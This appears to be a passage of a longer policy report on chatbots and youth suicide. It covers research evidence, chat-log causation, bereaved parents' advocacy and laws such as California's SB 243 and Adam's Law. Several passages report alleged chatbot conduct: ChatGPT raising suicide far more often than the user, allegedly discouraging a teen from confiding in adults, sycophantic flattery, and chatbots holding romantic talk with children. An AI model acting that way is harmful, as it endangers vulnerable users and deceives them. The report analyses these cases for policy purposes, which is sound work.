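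The 0.15% figure is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that it may change significantly, and that catching enough genuine cases means accepting some false alarms. For example, if 5 users in every 10,000 were really planning suicide, software that found all five and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would report about 15 in 10,000, or 0.15%, and two thirds of those would be false alarms. But the estimate also leaves out users who showed no explicit sign. The figure isn't evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, since about 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide over a year.

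### What researchers have found

Randomized trials are the best way to separate a chatbot's effect from the problems that lead people to use it, but they are far too small to measure suicide. At 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a four-week trial would need about 140,000 participants to expect one suicide. Researchers therefore measure outcomes such as loneliness or symptoms, which provide only indirect evidence about deaths.

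Studies of whether chatbots reduce loneliness have conflicting results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and that over the course of a week, people felt less lonely after their sessions. The 21-day Replika trial found no overall effect. The difference may come from timing, since people can feel better right after a chat without any lasting change.

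The strongest evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot users improved more, and those with depression saw their symptoms fall by about half on average. But staff supervised the conversations, and comparison with a waiting list tends to make a treatment look more effective because people on the list know they are getting nothing. The trial shows that a chatbot can help people in distress, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT or Character.AI does.

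Some users credit ordinary companion chatbots with keeping them alive. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died. The result still matters to the risk-benefit test, because a safeguard could lead to deaths if it drives away people a chatbot is helping.

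Evidence on delusions comes mostly from individual cases. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found a few dozen whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often by worsening delusions. They also found patients who had used chatbots constructively. The records can't show how common either outcome is, because clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because a patient who is becoming psychotic may use a chatbot more as a result of the illness. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania doesn't show what caused those signs either.

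These studies make both harm and benefit plausible, but they do not show the doubling of risk that a purely statistical case would need. An expert witness could use them to explain how a chatbot might worsen a crisis. A court would then rely largely on the person's history and the chat logs to decide whether it did so in a particular case.

### What chat logs can and cannot prove

A complete log shows what the user and the chatbot wrote, and in what order. The most useful evidence of causation in it would be a change of plan. If a user wrote that he was about to confide in his mother, the chatbot discouraged him, and he then said he would keep quiet, the log would connect a particular answer to a particular decision. If the chatbot only agreed with a decision he had already announced, its answer might be appalling but would be weaker evidence that it changed anything.

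Chat excerpts can mislead in favor of either side. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argued that the Raines' complaint had quoted selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December 2025, according to the company, the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The counts of referrals and mentions of suicide also need to be read alongside the transcripts, because neither count shows which messages mattered to Adam.

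Even a full transcript covers only what a person chose to type. Adam allegedly told ChatGPT that he was creating a fictional character, so jurors cannot take every message literally. OpenAI relies on his reported statement that people had ignored his cries for help, but the same caution applies to it. Family members, doctors, school records and other messages can show whether it was true, and what else was happening in his life.

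If OpenAI has kept the model and settings that Adam used, experts could also test the chatbot itself. They could give it the same conversation hundreds of times, record how often it gave a dangerous reply, and then repeat the test with a proposed safeguard. The tests would help show whether the reply came from the design or from chance, and whether a safer design would have prevented it. They couldn't show what Adam would have done after a different reply.

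Experts will also sometimes disagree about which replies were bad. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate its models' answers in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A jury will read the log knowing that the person died, which can make warning signs look more obvious than they were. Comparing the log with conversations in which users expressed similar thoughts and survived could help correct for this. OpenAI holds those conversations, but it would have to link them to death records to know who survived, and that would mean examining very private messages from people who have not sued anyone.

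## How did bereaved parents organise, and why were they heard?

Parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death have testified before the US Senate and lobbied state lawmakers, though no court has ruled that a chatbot caused a death. Two earlier campaigns, one against drunk driving in the United States and one about social media in Britain, showed how a family's loss could become a political demand.

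### Two earlier campaigns

In May 1980 a drunk driver killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner in California. He had earlier convictions for drunk driving, and the police told her mother, Candace, that he was unlikely to spend much time in prison. That year she founded Mothers Against Drunk Drivers, now Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD). In October she held a press conference in Washington with Cindi Lamb, whose baby daughter had been paralysed by a drunk driver. Local chapters spread across the country, and in 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that did not raise their drinking age to 21.

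Drunk driving was an old problem, and a similar group, Remove Intoxicated Drivers, had started in New York two years before MADD. Many people still thought of the deaths as accidents, but the mothers insisted that they were crimes. The sociologist Craig Reinarman argued in 1988 that MADD also benefited from blaming individual drivers more than the companies that sold alcohol, which suited the Reagan administration's emphasis on personal responsibility and gave brewers little reason to fight back.

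In 1992 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson described the campaign against drunk driving as a "consensus movement", meaning one with very wide support and almost no organised opposition. The chatbot parents also want the public to see certain deaths as preventable. But they blame some of the world's richest companies, so they face opponents that MADD mostly avoided.

The British campaign is a closer match. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017 after seeing a lot of material about self-harm online. Her death led to an inquest, a public hearing in which a coroner establishes how someone died without deciding who is legally liable. Executives from Meta and Pinterest had to answer questions there under oath. According to evidence at the inquest, Molly had saved, liked or shared 16,300 posts on Instagram in her last six months, 2,100 of them about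 suicide, self-harm or depression. In September 2022 the coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

Her father, Ian, set up the Molly Rose Foundation and joined other parents in a coalition called Bereaved Families for Online Safety. The government had published a draft online safety law before the inquest ended, so the law was not the families' idea. They pressed Parliament to pass the law and to help coroners get a dead child's data from technology companies. The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, lets the regulator demand such data for a coroner.

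American families rarely get an inquest like Molly's. A lawsuit can serve some of the same purposes, since discovery forces a company to hand over documents. But a company can settle before a judge or jury makes any findings, as Character Technologies did with Megan Garcia.

### Who does what in the American network

The chatbot parents joined a network that families had built over social media deaths. Fairplay, a children's advocacy charity, and David's Legacy Foundation founded ParentsSOS, a group of about 20 bereaved families. Maurine Molak started the foundation after her 16-year-old son, David, died by suicide following online bullying. ParentsSOS's *Survivor Parents Join the Fight to Protect Kids Online* introduced seven more parents who had joined to campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The bill's main provision is a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable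 steps to prevent certain harms to children.

The charity Fairplay claims in *Even in this moment, parents are a potent political force* that bereaved parents frighten even Mark Zuckerberg. Its *‘Good Morning America,’ New York Times spotlight survivor parents* describes appearances on breakfast television, newspaper advertisements and a billboard in Times Square.

Julie Scelfo, a former *New York Times* journalist, launched Mothers Against Media Addiction in 2024. Its name deliberately echoes MADD's. The group is open to any parent and organises local chapters. Among the chatbot plaintiffs, Matthew and Maria Raine started the Adam Raine Foundation, and Garcia started the Blessed Mother Family Foundation.

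Lawyers and professional advocates do much of the remaining work:

| Organisation | What it does | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Social Media Victims Law Center | Represents families in court | A share of what its clients win |
| Tech Justice Law | Brings lawsuits and advocates for new laws | Grants and donations |
| Center for Humane Technology | Advises lawyers, briefs journalists and lobbies | Grants and donations |
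| Common Sense Media | Reviews media for parents, tests chatbots and lobbies | Grants, donations and licensing fees |
| Fairplay | Supports ParentsSOS and lobbies | Grants and donations |

Law firms can afford years of discovery because they may eventually earn a fee, but the same incentive gives them a reason to choose cases they expect to win. Charities pay for research and lobbying that would never earn a fee. Together they can give a newly bereaved parent a lawyer, a technical adviser and a way to reach Congress within weeks.

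In the Raine case, for example, the Center for Humane Technology says it helped launch the suit and "drove vital messaging" about features such as flattery and memory. Its staff discussed the case on NBC News, Fox News, Bloomberg and *The Daily Show*, and it still uses the family's story when lobbying for regulation.

### From a complaint to a Senate hearing

The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and newspapers and broadcasters in several countries reported it at once. In September the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI and mentioned Adam's death. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children. One of its commissioners, Mark Meador, began his statement on the order with Adam's story. On 16 September, Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee.

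The suit was only one cause of all this. Senators were already angry with technology companies when they heard the Raines' story. Garcia had been speaking publicly about her son for almost a year. In August, the press had revealed internal Meta rules that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reported that lawmakers of both parties were responding partly to coverage of such rules and partly to the lawsuits. Two former Meta employees had also testified to another Senate subcommittee the week before.

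Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the subcommittee's hearing lawmakers' first major one on chatbot safety. Besides Raine and Garcia, the subcommittee heard from a Texas mother testifying as Jane Doe, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Doe said that her autistic son had begun to harm himself after using Character.AI and was now in residential treatment. She said that when she sued, the company forced the case into private arbitration and argued that its liability was capped at $100.

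Senator Katie Britt asked each witness for the one thing they most wanted from the companies or Congress. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the official record, contains their answers and the longer lists in their opening statements:

| Witness | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Doe | Safety testing and outside certification before release; the right to sue in open court |
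| Garcia | Age checks to keep under-18s off chatbots; testing before release; publication of the companies' research |
| Raine | A guarantee that ChatGPT is safe, or the withdrawal of GPT-4o; no discussion of suicide with minors |
| Torney | Age assurance; no companion chatbots for minors; liability for harm; freedom for states to pass their own laws |
| Prinstein | Frequent reminders that a chatbot isn't human; no posing as a therapist; a ban on selling children's data; clear rules on liability |

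These requests don't form a single programme. Garcia wanted children off chatbots altogether, whereas Prinstein's reminders would be useful only if children kept using them. Raine (2025), in *Written Testimony*, directed his "one request" at OpenAI rather than Congress, but no developer can guarantee how a language model will behave in every conversation. His later answers to senators, in *Questions for the Record*, were more practical, asking Congress to question Sam Altman, require safety testing and impose real penalties. He also rejected a public awareness campaign as the solution, because he thought it would shift responsibility from the company to parents.

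The companies sent no one to testify, although Hawley said he had invited Zuckerberg and others. OpenAI announced before the hearing that it was developing a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, according to Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025). Earlier lawsuits had helped bring about the hearing. Juliana Peralta's parents sued Character Technologies the same day, and two people at the hearing mentioned the new suit, giving it a national audience.

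Two days later Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. His office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) says his letters cited "several parents who lost their children to suicide". Only two of the three parents had lost a child, because Doe's son was alive.

### Why parents got a hearing

Prinstein warned the full Judiciary Committee about social media in 2023, and in 2025 he told the senators that the federal government had done little since. Senator Dick Durbin explained why families had more effect. He said that when real people described their tragedies, an issue that had been "far away came close to home" for the senators who were parents and grandparents. Several senators spoke about their own children that afternoon.

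In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that change becomes possible when three usually separate streams meet: problems that people worry about, policies that specialists have already worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. His account fits the hearing well. The parents made the problem vivid, both parties were hostile to large technology companies, and the senators had proposals ready. Hawley and Durbin each promoted legislation to let victims sue AI companies, and Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn promoted KOSA, which they had been working on for three years.

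Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined "focusing events" such as earthquakes and oil spills, which are sudden, rare and harmful, and which the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. A suicide at home doesn't fit that description, because hardly anyone outside the family hears about it, and the family may not know that a chatbot was involved. The Raines found Adam's chats when they searched his phone after his death. Juliana Peralta died in November 2023, but her chatbot conversations became public only when her parents sued 22 months later. A complaint makes the death a public event, with a date, a named defendant and messages that journalists can quote. This helps explain why lawsuits, rather than the deaths themselves, set off the coverage.

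There is only weak evidence for a more popular explanation, that Congress listens to parents because people care more about one identifiable victim than about statistics. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who had just been paid $5 gave an average of $2.38 when they read about one hungry girl and $1.14 when they read figures about hunger. But a 2016 analysis of 41 studies found that the effect was very small on average, and a large replication of the 2007 experiment in 2023 did not find it. The effect may be real in some settings, but senators deciding how to respond to parents are making a different kind of decision from people choosing how much of $5 to give away.

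Companies also find it harder to dispute a parent's account in public than an expert's statistics, because an executive who contradicts a mother about her own son looks cruel. Character.AI responded to the hearing with condolences and an offer to work with lawmakers. OpenAI did blame Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT, but it did so in a court filing two months later.

Experts mattered too. They were two of the five witnesses and made the most detailed proposals. Torney said that when his organisation's researchers posed as 14-year-olds and talked to Meta's chatbot about suicide, only about one conversation in five led to appropriate help. The parents gave senators a reason to pay attention to those tests.

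### Where parents campaigned and failed

Parents can get a hearing much more easily than they can get a law passed. Political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram argued in 1993 that politicians tend to treat children and mothers as deserving but politically weak. Such groups receive plenty of public sympathy, but less of the money and legal protection that stronger groups get. If so, parents would probably win speeches and hearings more often than costly rules for companies, and the history of KOSA looks much like that.

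The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it. ParentsSOS said its members were "heartbroken" when House leaders left the bill out of an end-of-year package. A House version released in November 2025 had no duty of care and included a clause to stop states from passing their own laws. The parents objected to this version in Fairplay's *Survivor Parents ‘Deeply Disappointed’ in House Version* (2025).

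The parents still had remarkable access to senior members of Congress. In one week in May 2026 they held a rally, attended a Senate hearing and met the Speaker of the House, according to Fairplay's *Moms get commitments from Cruz, Johnson*. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, came to the rally and promised that KOSA would be law by the end of the year, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz Promises to Pass the Kids Online* (2026) by the suicide-prevention charity SAVE.

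On 29 June the House passed a broader bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the bill calls for platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms instead of imposing a duty of care. But a late compromise let states pass stricter laws, and Fairplay credits ParentsSOS with that change.

A Senate committee approved KOSA unanimously on 5 August (Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). A week later, Molak was still asking for the duty of care (Cook (2026), in *San Antonio mother urges Congress to strengthen Kids Online Safety Act*). Tammy Rodriguez, a Connecticut mother who had lost her daughter Selena, was still asking for it on 1 October (Hagen (2026), in *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety*). After years of campaigning, the parents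 had changed the bill's text but had not obtained the duty of care, the provision they wanted most.

Gun control is a harder test of the idea that grief helps parents get heard. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The shooting fit Birkland's description of a focusing event in every respect, and bereaved parents lobbied senators in person. Yet in April 2013 a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Connecticut passed its own gun law that month, and in 2022 nine of the families settled a lawsuit against the maker of the rifle for $73 million. Sympathy for the families was not enough to defeat a well-organised opponent in Congress, but they made more progress in a state legislature and a court, where that opponent had fewer ways to block them.

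Parents have had more success blocking laws than passing them, which is usually harder. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, a vote ParentsSOS celebrated as a major victory. Many governors and state attorneys general had also opposed the ban, so the parents deserve only part of the credit.

Even in the states, parents who are heard don't necessarily control what goes into a law. Juliana Peralta's mother, Cynthia Montoya, approached Colorado lawmakers about protecting children from chatbots. But NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that technology companies had heavily influenced many state bills. Some that became law in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. Parents can persuade a legislature to take up the subject, but drafting the definitions takes lawyers and months of attention, which the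 companies can more easily provide.

### Do the parents speak for everyone who was harmed?

One criticism is that a few sympathetic cases are treated as typical. The families who reach Congress have a child's chat history, a lawyer and the strength to speak in public. A family that can't unlock a child's phone may never learn that a chatbot was involved. People who found a chatbot helpful in a crisis also don't appear as witnesses. Carolyn Iodice of FIRE, the free-speech organisation, made a related objection to the KIDS Act. She argued that some people will misuse any means of communication, and that the government should pursue those people rather than redesign the technology for everyone.

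Garcia told the senators that her son's case was not "rare or isolated", because she had spoken to parents across the country with similar experiences. Her account shows that the problem can recur, but not how common it is, since a bereaved campaigner naturally hears from people in the same position. Raine cited Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves, but the estimate doesn't show that the chatbot influenced them. However, a regulator doesn't need to know how common a failure is before asking a company to fix it, especially if the fix is cheap.

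Another criticism is that lawyers and donors steer the parents. Raine's testimony closely followed his complaint, including the 1,275 mentions of suicide and the week of safety testing, and both he and the Center for Humane Technology called ChatGPT a "suicide coach". Such overlap is expected, since lawyers normally help clients prepare testimony and the complaint is the family's own account. But it means that the suit, the press coverage and the testimony are not three independent sources of evidence.

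Garcia, who is a lawyer, and Montoya both settled with Character Technologies in January 2026 and kept campaigning, which suggests that pressuring the company was not their only motive. Fairplay, which helped to create ParentsSOS, said that the parents' position on the KIDS Act should take precedence over its own.

The families' interests and the lawyers' do overlap on legal immunity. SAVE's *Blackburn should stand firm on the Kids Online Safety Act*, an opinion piece, claims that Meta would accept KOSA's safeguards only in return for immunity from lawsuits and state laws. It argues that parents should not have to choose between justice for their own child and protection for other people's children. The lawyers also have a financial reason to oppose immunity, because it would end their cases.

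The criticism that adults are overlooked is the hardest to answer. Six of the seven users in the suits filed together in November 2025 were adults, and some of their parents are grieving too. Yet the three parents at the hearing all spoke about teenagers, and the bill that Garcia and the Raines support most strongly, the GUARD Act, would keep companion chatbots away from under-18s. It would do little for adults like Zane Shamblin, who was 23.

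Raine told Britt that parental controls were the bare minimum and that he wouldn't want a 20-year-old to be spoken to as his son had been. Adults have also organised, most visibly in the Human Line Project, a support group that a young Canadian, Etienne Brisson, started in 2025 for people whose chatbot use had led to delusions. But lawmakers, who already restrict what children can buy and watch, are warier of telling adults what they may talk about. An adult who believed a chatbot's flattery may also get less sympathy than a child.

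### Disagreements among the groups

The groups disagree about how much to accept from the companies. In April 2026 the Raines, Garcia and Mandi Furniss, another mother, wrote to Senate leaders supporting the GUARD Act, which the Judiciary Committee then approved unanimously, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senators Push Crackdown On AI Chatbots*. They warned against bills with "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support". Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) took this as a reference to a rival bill by Cruz and Senator Brian Schatz. That bill, which OpenAI favoured, would give parents control through family accounts.

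Common Sense Media has been more willing to bargain. It partnered with OpenAI in 2024, and in January 2026 the two merged their competing proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI. Other child-safety advocates thought the joint version gave OpenAI too much. A deal can produce safeguards sooner, but it may also make it harder for the organisation to criticise its partner later.

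Meta's settlement with the states in August 2026 also divided the campaign's allies. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, called the settlement a historic step by a movement of "parent survivors", advocates and lawyers, but thought it left Meta's business model largely intact. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor, feared it was a "Trojan horse" that would let the industry write its own rules.

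Bereaved parents in Britain have disagreed over whether to ban under-16s from social media. Ian Russell opposed a ban in January 2026, arguing that the government should enforce and strengthen the existing law, while others campaigned for one.

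## Which laws and government lawsuits followed?

While Congress was still arguing over KOSA, some states passed chatbot laws. New York's law came first. Lawmakers attached it to the state budget in May 2025, and it took effect in November. Companies that offer AI companions there must look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users who show them to a crisis service. They must also tell every user, including adults, that no human is replying, at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it lasts. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $15,000 a day.

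California followed with SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes the law as the first of its kind in the country, although New York's was five months older. Unlike New York's law, SB 243 lets injured people sue.

### The working parts of SB 243

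California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as any system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, regardless of how its maker markets it. A legislative analysis, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), therefore counts general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots. The law exempts bots that only handle customer service, as well as some game characters and some smart speakers.

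| Part of the law | What the company must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | State that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled | Does nothing for users who know it is a machine and depend on it anyway |
| Suicide protocol | Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including crisis referrals | Sets no standard for how well the protocol must work |
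| Duties toward minors | Disclose that it is AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions | Applies only if the company knows the user is a minor |
| Reporting | From 1 July 2027, give the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly count of crisis referrals and a description of its protocols | Counts referrals, not what happened after them |
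| Private right to sue | Pay the injured person's losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, plus legal fees | The person must show that the violation caused the injury |

Adam Raine's case might have gone much the same way under this law. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly referred him to help, and a referral is the one thing the law specifically requires in a protocol. Requiring a protocol doesn't guarantee that companion chatbots will stop speaking to children about suicide, although Megan Garcia said when Newsom signed the bill that they would no longer be able to.

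An earlier version of the bill would also have required regular independent audits and an annual count of how often a chatbot had brought up suicide, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Legislators dropped both requirements. The count would have been useful, since the Raines allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as their son did. The number of referrals is harder to interpret, because it can rise when more users are in danger or when the company gets better at noticing them.

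SB 243 leaves existing legal claims in place. A family could still sue for wrongful death and might also cite a breach of the law as evidence of negligence.

### The veto and the ballot measure

SB 243 regulates companies' procedures. In the same session the legislature passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have regulated what the chatbot could do. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexual conversation.

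Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, arguing that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. His concern was reasonable, because a language model can produce almost anything in a long enough conversation, and few companies could show that a harmful answer was unforeseeable. Parents like Garcia, who wanted children off chatbots altogether, might have favored the bill for that reason. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed the bill. Newsom promised to work on another bill the following year.

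A week after the veto of AB 1064, its sponsor, Common Sense Media, filed a ballot measure that reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI prepared a rival measure that largely repeated existing law, CalMatters (2026) reported. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations replaced both measures with the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required age assurance and parental controls, and banned simulated romance with children and advertising aimed at them, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

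Critics objected to the use of a ballot measure as well as to its contents. One told LAist that if voters approved the measure, later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which would make it hard to respond to new dangers. In March 2026 a coalition of advocates published an open letter against letting OpenAI write its own rules. The sponsors halted the campaign, and the proposal became the starting point for two bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023.

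### Adam's Law

The lawmakers who wrote the two bills united behind SB 1119 and named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 along with 12 other bills to protect children online. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

SB 243 protects minors only if the company knows their age. Adam's Law requires companies to either determine users' ages, mainly from a signal that phones and computers will send to apps, or give everyone the protections meant for children. For under-18s, the default settings switch off notifications and most memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change those settings. Adam's average daily use had allegedly reached nearly twice that two-hour limit.

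The company must also assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from telling an adult about a problem, claiming to be conscious or expressing romantic interest, among other things. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

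Under the final text of California's law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. News coverage suggested a stricter rule. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The final text requires a company to notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows from the child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. That duty could have mattered in Adam's case, because he allegedly told ChatGPT about his attempts, but a court would first have to decide whether a company "knows" about conversations that only its software has processed.

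Lawmakers weakened several other provisions during the summer. The June version required yearly audits, but the final law requires one every two years, starting by 2029, and exempts companies with under $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. That exemption probably covers many companion-chatbot makers. Lawmakers also removed an explicit provision for punitive damages and a plan to let researchers use audit data.

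The wording on sycophancy also changed. The June version would have covered answers that validate users to keep them engaged and are likely to impair their judgement. The final version covers "excessive praise or flattery" out of proportion to the context. That is easier to prove, but it could miss a chatbot that calmly agrees with a dangerous belief.

The timetable also seems to leave a gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, but the replacement duties begin six months later. Unless another law fills the gap, neither statute would require break reminders for minors or measures against sexual content in the first half of 2027. The suicide protocol would remain in force throughout.

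Other states also legislated in 2026. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described them in June as acting where Congress had not. New York passed a second chatbot bill, S 9051, which builds on the language of the vetoed AB 1064, according to the California committee's analysis. Two child-advocacy groups wanted California to copy parts of S 9051.

### How far did parents and lawsuits cause these laws?

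Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, three months after Garcia sued and about seven months before the Raines did, so the bill can't have begun with the Raine case. Garcia held a press conference with Padilla and testified for the bill at several hearings. After the Raines sued in August, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Adam's death. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate passed it by 33 to 3 the next day.

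The margins were so wide that the bill would probably have passed without the letter. California lawmakers also had other reasons to act, including years of concern about social media and children. The account of Garcia's role comes from Padilla's office, which benefits from showing him beside a bereaved mother. Still, her suit had made the danger public before Padilla introduced the bill, and the suicide protocol addresses the failure she alleged. She therefore plausibly influenced the choice of subject, though her influence was evidently not enough to keep the audits in the bill.

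The Raines' influence on Adam's Law looks stronger at first. On the day Newsom signed it, Maria Raine held a photograph of her son beside two lawmakers at an event in Sausalito, as Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows. Back in April, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had described his death as a warning rather than an "edge case", according to Assemblymember Wicks's office (2026). The law also resembles what the Raines had asked a court to order:

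| What the Raines asked the court for | What Adam's Law requires |
|---|---|
| Age verification, parental consent and controls | Age assurance and parental controls, but no general requirement of consent |
| An automatic end to conversations about methods | Reasonable measures against encouraging self-harm |
| Reports to parents of suicidal thoughts | A parental alert or a direct crisis-line connection when a threat is imminent |
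| Warnings about psychological dependence | Usage reminders, and measures against encouraging emotional reliance |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | An independent audit every two years |
| Deletion of models built on minors' conversations | Nothing comparable |

The legislators may not have taken these ideas from the lawsuit. Bauer-Kahan had introduced AB 1064 in February 2025, before Adam died, and *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, traces the restrictions on harmful answers to that bill. The abandoned ballot measure supplied the broader framework. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general had also written to 13 AI companies asking for independent audits, safety tests and protections for children.

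Another possible explanation is that OpenAI, which had opposed AB 1064, supported Adam's Law. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI praised it for treating AI differently from social media and for preserving "responsible uses of memory". The final text lets users aged 16 and 17 have more memory than the June version allowed by default.

Legislators also amended the bill on the Friday before it passed, narrowing when families can sue. A child who claims emotional harm, for example, must show serious distress. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman had tried to lobby Newsom, but that it was unclear whether he had played any part in the changes. Someone familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week.

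The evidence suggests that the Raines did more to get Adam's Law passed than to shape its contents. Most of the law's ideas already existed, and the threat of a ballot measure had given both OpenAI and the legislature a reason to negotiate. Adam's story made it harder to vote against the law. In a statement that Padilla's office published, his parents called it a "much needed step forward".

### What Congress and the FTC have done

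The GUARD Act, which Garcia and the Raines support, goes further than Adam's Law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. That version would ban AI companions for under-18s and require companies to verify every chatbot user's age. Chatbots would have to disclose regularly that they are not human and have no professional licence. Companies could face criminal fines of up to $100,000 for knowingly offering chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in spring 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by early December.

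The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. For claims under the act, that would settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Unlike the GUARD Act, it would help adults as well as children. The bill doesn't appear to have left committee.

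Senators have kept introducing bills. John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). In August, the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA and three other child-safety measures, some of them about chatbots. Several senators had called the House's rival package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Lawmakers agree that children need protection, but none of their competing bills has become federal law yet.

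The FTC acted sooner but with less force. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they made money from users' engagement, tested their chatbots for harm to children, enforced age limits and handled personal data. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, though Padilla's office called this an investigation. The FTC can publish what it learns or use it in a later case. The orders don't require a company to change its chatbot, and the FTC doesn't appear to have published its findings.

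### Attempts to override state laws

After the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025, the White House looked for other ways to limit them. In November, according to Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws* (2025), it was drafting an executive order to have the Justice Department challenge the laws in court, and working with Republicans to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill. The bill did not include the moratorium, but President Donald Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025.

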